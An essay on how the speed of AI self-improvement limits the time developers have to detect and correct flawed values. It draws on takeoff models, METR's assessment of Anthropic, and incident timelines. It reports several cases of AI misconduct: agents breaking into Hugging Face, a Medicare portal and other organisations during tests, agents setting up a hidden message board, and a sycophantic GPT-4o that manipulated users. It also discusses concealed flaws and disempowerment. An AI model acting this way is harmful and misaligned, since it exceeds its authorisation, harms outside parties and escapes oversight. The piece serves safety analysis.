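# How Much Correction Time Slower AI Self-Improvement Buys

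## What is the correction window, and why would speed affect it?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Some researchers expect this to make AI progress much faster, and one worry is that developers would have less time to correct mistakes. Training can leave a model with a flawed value, meaning a goal or disposition that its developers did not intend and would remove if they knew of it. Developers can retrain or withdraw such a model today, but if models come to design their own successors, there may be a point after which nobody can. The correction window is the time between when a flawed value arises and that point. The case for slowing AI down rests partly on the idea that a slower pace would make this window longer.

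### From Good's argument to AI-assisted research

The statistician Irving John Good made the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. A machine with flawed values might not meet that condition. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the argument does not depend on it.

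Good's argument implies a direction for AI self-improvement but not its speed. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the self-improvement loop can be real and still run slowly. Lambert takes roughly this view in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger than it is now just to sustain itself.

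People also use the term loosely, as Naam points out, for anything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that improves itself unaided. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". The broader sense is more useful for thinking about correction, because developers can lose control of a process well before they stop taking part in it. As an early sign of this, Anthropic reports that its Claude models already write so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

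The loop exists today in partial form. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, then spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's November 2026 findings that the models served mostly as research assistants and humans remained in control, though progress ran about twice as fast as a year earlier. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder takes METR to have concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

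In a small experiment, the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent speed up the training of Nanochat, a small chatbot of his own. He had already spent months cutting the training time to just over two hours. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, the agent cut it to one hour and 48 minutes in two days, and to one hour and 39 minutes five days after that. Its changes, such as better starting values for the training run, were mundane, but Karpathy had missed them. This was not a closed loop, because the agent was speeding up a much smaller model rather than building its own replacement.

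### How a model acquires a value that nobody chose

Developers shape a model's values indirectly, through training. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers so that highly rated answers become more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and training also strengthens whatever else tends to accompany a high score.

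OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless and unusually well-documented case. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including a "Nerdy" one that OpenAI trained its models to make playful. Although no one intended this, the reward for playfulness gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI later audited. The models began to use creatures in many of their metaphors. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

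As mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers it used to train a later model, GPT-5.5. Developers often train models on text written by other models, so a tic in one generation can pass to the next.

A fondness for goblins may not be a value, but it developed through the mechanism that matters for values. A reward with an unnoticed side effect produced a disposition, which spread beyond the setting that produced it and then appeared in a successor.

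### The four steps of a correction

To correct a flaw, someone has to notice it, diagnose its cause, repair the model and verify that the repair worked. OpenAI went through all four steps with the goblins and had some trouble with each.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, which did not look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI found the cause only months later, when a bigger jump with GPT-5.4 prompted a second analysis that traced the pattern to the Nerdy personality's reward signal. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training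 data.

The next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone knew what caused the goblins, and employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, saw them at once. OpenAI added a written instruction telling the model to avoid them. The instruction suppresses the goblins but leaves the trained disposition in place, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

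Two durations describe a correction. *Detection lag* is the time from the moment a flaw arises to the moment someone with the power to act recognises it. *Repair time* covers the remaining steps: finding the cause, retraining or replacing the model, and verifying the result. A correction succeeds only if

detection lag + repair time < correction window.

The goblin case shows that even the first of these can be hard to date. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before November, and it is debatable whether a brief look at numbers that raised no alarm counts as recognition. The personality was retired about four months after that first clear sighting. None of this was dangerous, because the window was still wide open, meaning that nothing about the model prevented people from changing it. A window might close if, for example, a model learned to conceal a flaw or people came to depend on the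 model too heavily to withdraw it.

### Why the ratio matters

Whether a three-month correction is quick depends on how much AI improves in the meantime. One measure of AI capability is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a human would need. If this length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(c/d) during a correction that takes *c* months.

| Doubling time of task length | Doublings during a three-month correction | Growth in task length |
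|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.125 | 1.09 times |
| 7 months | 0.43 | 1.35 times |
| 4 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 times |

The middle rows use the earlier and more recent paces that Anthropic reports, and the outer rows are hypothetical. With a doubling time of two years, the frontier has moved little by the time developers finish the repair. With a doubling time of one month, it has moved three doublings ahead, and the repaired model may be several generations out of date. If its successors inherited the flaw, the repair leaves the flaw in place in the systems that now matter.

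The doubling time, d, affects the correction window to the extent that rising capability closes it. If people lose the ability to change a flawed value after two more doublings of task length, the window is 2*d, which is four years in the top row and two months in the bottom one. A correction that takes three months would be too late in the bottom row. Slower AI progress would not extend a window that closed on a fixed calendar date.

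Correction might speed up too. When OpenAI was looking for the source of the goblins, it used Codex to compare training outputs, so AI was already doing part of the diagnosis. If every step of a correction accelerated along with capability, the ratio would stay the same and the amount of calendar time would hardly matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the general point that uniform acceleration would only make the same history happen sooner. But human thought and institutional schedules are hard to accelerate, so speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing people down. By the paper's calculation, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace of technological change. This is equivalent to keeping the historical pace but having everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

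Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the comparison as a difference between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The first term stands for what AI systems can do, and the second for people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. Neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can compute G, and the equation is only a way of framing the problem. It helps to separate the size of the gap from its rate of change, because a gap may still leave an adequate margin while it widens, or may already be unsafe even if it stays constant. In the latter case, slowing down until the gap stops growing would not be enough.

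### Three meanings of "slower"

Calls to slow AI down can mean at least three things: a later start, a longer interval between capability levels, or a halt at one level. These options have quite different effects on the time available for correction.

Suppose that, without intervention, a developer would reach some level of capability in January 2028 and double it by May, which gives it four months at the first level. Starting a year later moves both dates back a year, but the developer still has four months. Stretching the doubling time to twelve months gives the developer a year at that level and at each level after it. Halting for a year at the first level extends the time there to sixteen months but leaves the usual four at the next.

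So a later start does not lengthen the time available at a given level. It could still help if researchers spend the extra year on better tools, which would shorten detection lag and repair time. But a later start could also backfire by shortening the intervals that follow it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord warns that a moratorium might let computing power accumulate, or leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race when the moratorium ends.

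A longer interval helps at every level, including with flaws that first arise in a later model. Progress need not feel slow as a result. In a July 2026 interview introduced by Rodriguez and Cox, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses "Plan A", his proposal for a more gradual and reversible transition to advanced AI. Under that plan, the economy would still roughly double every year.

A halt puts all the extra time at one point in development, so its value depends heavily on when it happens. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) and then pause briefly before full deployment. A pause at that point would let researchers examine the actual system, whereas a halt today would leave them guessing about its properties. Bostrom also warns that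 a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A halt also does nothing directly to fix flaws that first appear after it ends.

### The long-run stakes

Most software faults are temporary, but flawed values could lead to value lock-in, a state in which the values shaping the future persist for a very long time and can no longer be revised. Self-improving AI is one way this could happen. Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of restoring it, and they note that people might remain alive and prosperous throughout. On their definition, handing decisions to machines counts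 as permanent disempowerment only if people cannot undo it.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that even an extremely long delay would be worth accepting to reduce existential risk. He defines an existential risk as one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and bad lock-in would plausibly fall under the second part. Every year of delay in settling the cosmos means that an enormous number of possible lives are never lived. But galaxies last for billions of years, so the delay loses only a small fraction of the possible future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If a good future would last *T* years, a delay of *d* years loses roughly a fraction *d*/*T* of it, and cutting the risk by *p* saves roughly a fraction *p*. Even if *T* is only one billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage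 point offsets a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years".

That conclusion depends on counting people who do not yet exist. For those alive now, delay means that some will die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, considers only their interests and mostly recommends waiting a few years at most, though he says in the online discussion of the paper that he would not necessarily endorse this stance all things considered. The 2026 paper also models how fast safety work reduces the risk during a delay, which the 2003 paper takes as given. When that progress is very slow, waiting usually gains little. The 2003 argument estimates how long a delay would be worth accepting to reduce existential risk by one percentage point, but it does not show that delay would achieve that reduction. By the same reasoning, a delay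 that left the risk unchanged would be a pure loss.

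## How fast could self-improvement go, and how fast is it going now?

How far AI advances during a correction depends on its doubling time, and forecasts of that under self-improvement range from days to years. Researchers disagree about how much AI can speed up its own development, though some of the disagreement is only about words because they use "fast" and "slow" in several senses.

### What counts as fast

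A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by duration as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) or fast (minutes, hours or days). The classes reflect what people could do during the takeoff. Decades would leave time to build institutions and train experts, but in a takeoff of a few hours people could rely only on preparations they had already made.

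In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth to define takeoff speed instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with around 3% now. Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely than a fast one. He also pointed out that a slow takeoff would not mean a later one, because AI would be having large effects on the economy earlier.

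The two definitions can classify the same takeoff differently. Suppose a company takes its models from human level to far beyond it in eighteen months, while most other firms are still learning to use the previous generation. That is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition, but a fast one by Christiano's if the economy then goes straight to doubling within a year. Bostrom's classes are more directly relevant to correction time. Christiano's definition is more relevant to warning, since a world economy growing at 19% a year would be hard to miss.

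In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought measures speed by how many years of AI progress, at the recent rate, would fit into one calendar year. This measure is easier to convert into doublings. If three years of progress fit into one, each doubling takes a third as long as it used to, on average. Forethought puts the chance of more than three years of progress in one at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten at about 20%. Those odds depend on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

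### Why doublings get shorter or longer

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, meaning the algorithms, training data and everything else that improves a model apart from more hardware. Write S for the level of the software and E for the total research effort spent on it so far, and suppose that

S = E^r.

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. Doubling the total effort quadruples the software level if *r* is 2, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if *r* is 0.5.

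To double S, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before it. But the AI systems doing the research run on the software they are improving, so the effort they supply each month is proportional to S, and by the time the next doubling starts they are supplying twice as much. Dividing the extra effort needed by the extra effort available gives the rule:

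next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1).

Starting from a doubling time of four months, the rule gives these sequences.

| Returns to research (*r*) | First five doublings, in months | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1 | 11 months |
| 1.2 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8, 2.5 | 16 months |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8, 13.1 | 40 months |

Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on whether *r* is above or below 1. At exactly 1, the pace stays steady, which still gives a 32-fold improvement in 20 months. Below 1, AI keeps improving itself, but each round takes longer than the last, much as Lambert argues. Above 1, each round is shorter than the last. With *r* at 2, all the doublings after the fifth, however many there are, would fit into about two and a half months, so a correction that took three months would never catch up. The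 rule eventually breaks down in this case, because nothing can improve infinitely in finite time. So *r* must fall at some point, but it could stay high for long enough to matter.

Forethought's formula has an extra factor *p* in the exponent, which becomes p(1/r − 1). The simpler rule sets *p* to 1. A lower *p* reflects diminishing returns to adding more labour at once, for instance because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. It makes doubling times change more gradually, but in the same direction. With *r* at 2 and *p* at 0.5, the doublings would take 4, 3.4, 2.8, 2.4 and 2 months.

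Estimating *r* means comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software doubles twice while total effort doubles once, *r* is 2. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects the evidence, which is rough. For language models, one analysis found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Another found that the cost of running a model of given ability halved every 3.6 months. Forethought chose a figure between the two, six months. Efficiency in image recognition doubled more slowly, about every 15 months. Using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort, Forethought concluded that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. That would put *r* above 1, though not by a wide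 margin.

### Fixed computing power and slow experiments

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and better software does not produce more chips. Forethought treats research input as a product of labour L and computing power C:

research input = L^α × C^(1 − α).

If α is 0.5 and computing power stays fixed, doubling the labour multiplies research input by only 1.4. In the acceleration rule, this multiplies *r* by α, so an *r* of 2 becomes 1 and a loop that would have sped up holds its pace.

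After adjusting for this, Forethought estimates that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates further once AI has taken over the research. The formula may overestimate the acceleration, because it assumes that enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If experiments took up half of all research time and nobody could shorten them, infinitely fast thinking would only double the pace. However, computing power will keep growing. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, notes that it is tripling every year.

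Training runs also cause delay, since a new generation of models can take months to train. More efficient algorithms can shorten the runs, but a developer who uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner cannot use the same gain to train a better model. When Forethought simulated putting part of software progress into faster training, its broad conclusion still held.

Software will also run into limits. Forethought assumes that 6 to 16 more tenfold gains in efficiency are possible after full automation, and that *r* declines steadily to zero as those gains run out. It admits this range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

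The simulation begins with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies the labour by 900. Forethought guesses that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. It bases this partly on a survey of five researchers, who expected overall AI progress to speed up by a factor of 2 to 20. In the model, there is about a 40% chance that three years of progress would fit into four months, and about a 10% chance that ten years would.

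Forethought tells readers not to trust the exact numbers, and others have reached quite different ones. Forethought reports that Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold, and that Yudkowsky (2013) thought it might take "months or years, or days or seconds".

The model's most important assumption for correction time may be that nobody pauses to understand what the AI systems have done or to check that they are safe. It estimates how fast the loop would run if nobody slowed it down, and any waiting period that developers or governments imposed would add time to that estimate.

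### What is it that doubles?

So far "doubling" has meant a doubling of software level. Other forecasts use other measures, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models master each new test too quickly for any single test to track them for long. So METR combined three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours, and rated each task by how long a person needs for it. That put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as models that write complex programs. A doubling here means that a model has gone from, say, one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks, not that it is twice as intelligent or useful.

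Effective compute combines hardware with software efficiency. If new algorithms get the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Forethought says it has recently grown about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. A single doubling does not do much. Forethought cites a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase, or 20 doublings, might yield 1,000 times as many AI researchers, thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

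An index score combines results from many tests into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. The number of points that models gain each year can double, but a doubling of the score itself would mean nothing, because the scale's designers chose where to put zero.

The number of doublings of effective compute needed to double task length can change. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Forethought assumes, it is about two if task length doubles every seven months, but only slightly more than one if it doubles every four. The difference between the two measures is greatest in forecasts of full automation. Forethought's model starts from a software doubling time of three months, which the median eightfold speed-up cuts to about 11 days, so two doublings would take about three weeks. Mistaking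 these for doublings of task length would make the time available for correction seem to shrink much faster than the model implies.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence about the current speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount.

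The central number is METR's estimate that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the difficulty of the test tasks is assumed to be distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

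The estimate depends heavily on which models are included, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the early scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the change.

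Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to newer models that METR could include. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump followed by the old pace. With the internal models added, a lasting change in pace looks more plausible. Several of these models came in quick succession, and The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October 2026.

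The gains have been shown only on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, such as making a program run faster. Nobody knows how far the gains extend to choosing which experiments are worth running. Judging whether a model has picked up a flawed value is not a well-specified task either, so capability could be speeding up in the areas that help least with correction.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers must now rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reprints, writing that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating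 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions that the company was about to sell shares to the public. McCandlish's safety concern is reasonable, but it also suits a company in that position. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The public version left out how close the estimate was. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical effect on correction time, but it mattered because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the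 July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, and that other factors contributed a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

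Kwa, writing before METR's assessment, had tried to estimate the contribution of AI from the outside, in an analysis that some of his METR colleagues dispute. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take up half of a researcher's time and that AI speeds up nothing else. A standard economic model then gives an increase in each researcher's output of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The effect on the whole company is smaller because research also depends on computing power. Using a formula from Greenblatt, in which overall speed grows as labour to the power 0.55, Kwa gets

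2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77.

This is close to METR's figure, and if 80% of a doubling comes from AI, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.8. The match is partly luck, because AI tends to write longer code than people do for the same job, and some of the new code is barely useful, such as a tool nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa tries correcting for length with an admittedly shaky factor of 1.83, and allows for AI helping less with high-stakes code. Each researcher's output then rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1, which by Greenblatt's formula is an overall speed-up of 1.4 to 1.5.

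Anthropic's staff give much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, and one of its earlier experiments supports that caution. Software developers in that experiment believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Even if the 12-fold gain were real, the overall speed-up under Greenblatt's formula would be only about 3.9-fold, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the result.

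### Does a doubled pace mean the loop is taking off?

AI self-improvement is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration, and METR's number could not settle the question. Bringing AI into research speeds it up, which shortens the doubling time once. Whether later doublings keep getting shorter depends on *r*, but METR measured only the speed. A company with an *r* of 0.7 could double its pace by adopting AI assistants and then gradually slow down again, but for the first few months it would look the same as a company with an *r* of 2. Telling them apart would take several doublings in a row, and so far the trend has changed only once.

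A bend in the trend can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several growth curves on four measures of AI capability by checking how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models were an improvement in technique, and they would have bent the trend whether or not AI had helped to invent them.

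This is consistent with Naam's estimate that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The estimate may be somewhat out of date, because he published it in September 2026, before METR reported on the unreleased models. But METR also found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. The pace of research can double while it still depends on human researchers to choose the experiments and on a growing supply of chips, even if the loop can't run on its own.

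On the other side, METR saw nothing likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. It was not confident about this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Thezvi takes the absence of clear obstacles as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads and gets near-full automation by the end of 2027. Such extrapolations assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. If they are harder, the tasks still left to humans could limit how fast the research goes.

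The evidence for a real speed-up at Anthropic, somewhere between 1.4 and 2 times, is fairly strong, but the evidence that this speed-up is leading to further speed-ups is still weak. A planner concerned with correction time should take both possibilities seriously, because a self-reinforcing speed-up would become clear only after some of that time had gone.

The table below converts these cases into doubling times for task length. The conversion relies on two rough assumptions, that growth in task length speeds up in proportion to the other measures and that the baseline is the four-month doubling time Anthropic reports. The last two rows apply the acceleration rule directly to task length.

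| Scenario | Doubling time of task length | Doublings during a three-month correction |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace reported by Anthropic | 7 months | 0.4 |
| Recent pace reported by Anthropic | 4 months | 0.75 |
| 1.4 times the recent pace (METR, all developers' models) | 2.9 months | 1 |
| 1.9 times the recent pace (METR, Anthropic's models) | 2.1 months | 1.4 |
| Three years of progress in one (Forethought, about 60% likely) | 1.3 months | 2.3 |
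| Ten years of progress in one (Forethought, about 20% likely) | 12 days | 7.5 |
| Accelerating loop, *r* = 2 | 4 months, falling to 1 by the fifth doubling | 0.75 at first, about 6 from the fifth doubling |
| Slowing loop, *r* = 0.7 | 4 months, rising to 13 by the fifth doubling | 0.75 at first, 0.2 from the fifth doubling |

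## How long does a flawed value go unnoticed?

The table above assumes that a correction takes three months, but much of the time a real correction takes can pass before anyone notices the flaw. OpenAI took months to trace the goblins, even though every user could see them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published dated accounts of more serious failures, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) entered computer systems without permission. The developers recognised one of these failures after nine days and others only after two or three months.

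### The four parts of detection lag

Before a developer can act on a flaw, a situation has to bring it out, something has to record what the model did, someone has to recognise the behaviour as a flaw, and the finding has to reach a person with the power to respond. Detection lag is the sum of these delays:

detection lag = exposure + recording + recognition + escalation.

A flawed disposition can go unnoticed for a long time because it stays invisible until something triggers it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report attributes much of the misbehaviour to tasks that may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents had improvised an unauthorised message board to trade information, and 93% of the tasks they discussed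 there came from those 198. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join in. A test with only solvable tasks and tight limits on reasoning would probably have shown much less of this behaviour.

If a flaw appears in a fraction *q* of runs, and a developer makes *n* runs a day, the average wait before it first appears is 1/(*qn*) days. For *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer making 1,000 runs a day would wait 23.5 days on average, and one making 10,000 would wait just over two. More computing power therefore shortens the wait by allowing more runs a day. These figures treat the runs as independent, which is optimistic, since four of the six came from the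 same test.

But *q* depends on the setting. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. A developer testing under those conditions could need more than 100 times as many runs to see the same tendency. If no test includes the situation that matters, *q* is zero and extra runs won't reveal the flaw. For example, a model that would abuse control over its successor's training may show no sign of this until someone gives it that control.

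Recording takes almost no time if someone has set it up. Anthropic had transcripts of its breaches all along, but the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian government's systems also failed to detect an OpenAI agent getting into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

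Recognising a flawed value means reading the record and judging it. AI systems can do much of the reading, so more computing power speeds it up. Once Anthropic started looking through its transcripts, it found all three incidents by the next day, but it had taken about three months to start, and did so only because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Judgement is harder to speed up because the same behaviour can be good in one task and bad in another. OpenAI points out that developers often want agents to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to tell resourcefulness from cheating.

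Escalation is only as fast as the people doing it. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered. More computing power would not have shortened that six-week delay.

### Four incidents and their dates

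The oldest of the four incidents is also the closest to a flaw in a model's values. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread public complaints before the company withdrew the update.

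The dates for the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's test breaches come from the two developers. For the Medicare incident, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

| Incident | Began | Developer recognised it | Who noticed first | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 (release) | By 28 April 2025 (rollback began) | Apparently users | 3 days at most |
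| Anthropic's test breaches | April 2026 (earliest) | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | About 3 months |
| Hugging Face, counted from the first related attempt | 8 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | 73 days |
| Hugging Face, counted from the intrusion | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 (18 June in the US) | By 12 August 2026 | OpenAI, in a search of old runs | 54 days at most |

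The GPT-4o update had by far the shortest lag. The public was using the model from the first day, so exposure took almost no time. Anyone could recognise the flattery, and people complained in public, where OpenAI was very likely to see it.

The Hugging Face incident appears twice because its length depends on what counts as the beginning. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents nine days after they entered Hugging Face's systems. But an agent first tried to get around OpenAI's network restrictions on 8 May, through the internal service that later agents exploited. OpenAI had several opportunities to notice the problem between those dates. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI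 to take the affected service offline and fix weaknesses in it, but the tests resumed on 7 July.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a concerned customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, while following up an alert about something else they had done.

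Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. The 27 June alert was reasonably quick, coming a day after the agents first compromised the service. But the responders seem to have treated what they found as software weaknesses they could patch, rather than as evidence of what the agents were inclined to do. Patching one route did not change that inclination, and the agents found another route within days.

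In the Medicare case, the delay continued after OpenAI knew about the problem. According to Information Age, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later. The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the original email. The total delay was 92 days, at least 38 of them after OpenAI had recognised the problem.

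In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its handling of the incident. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it is better to tell people early, "even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

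### What the dates leave out

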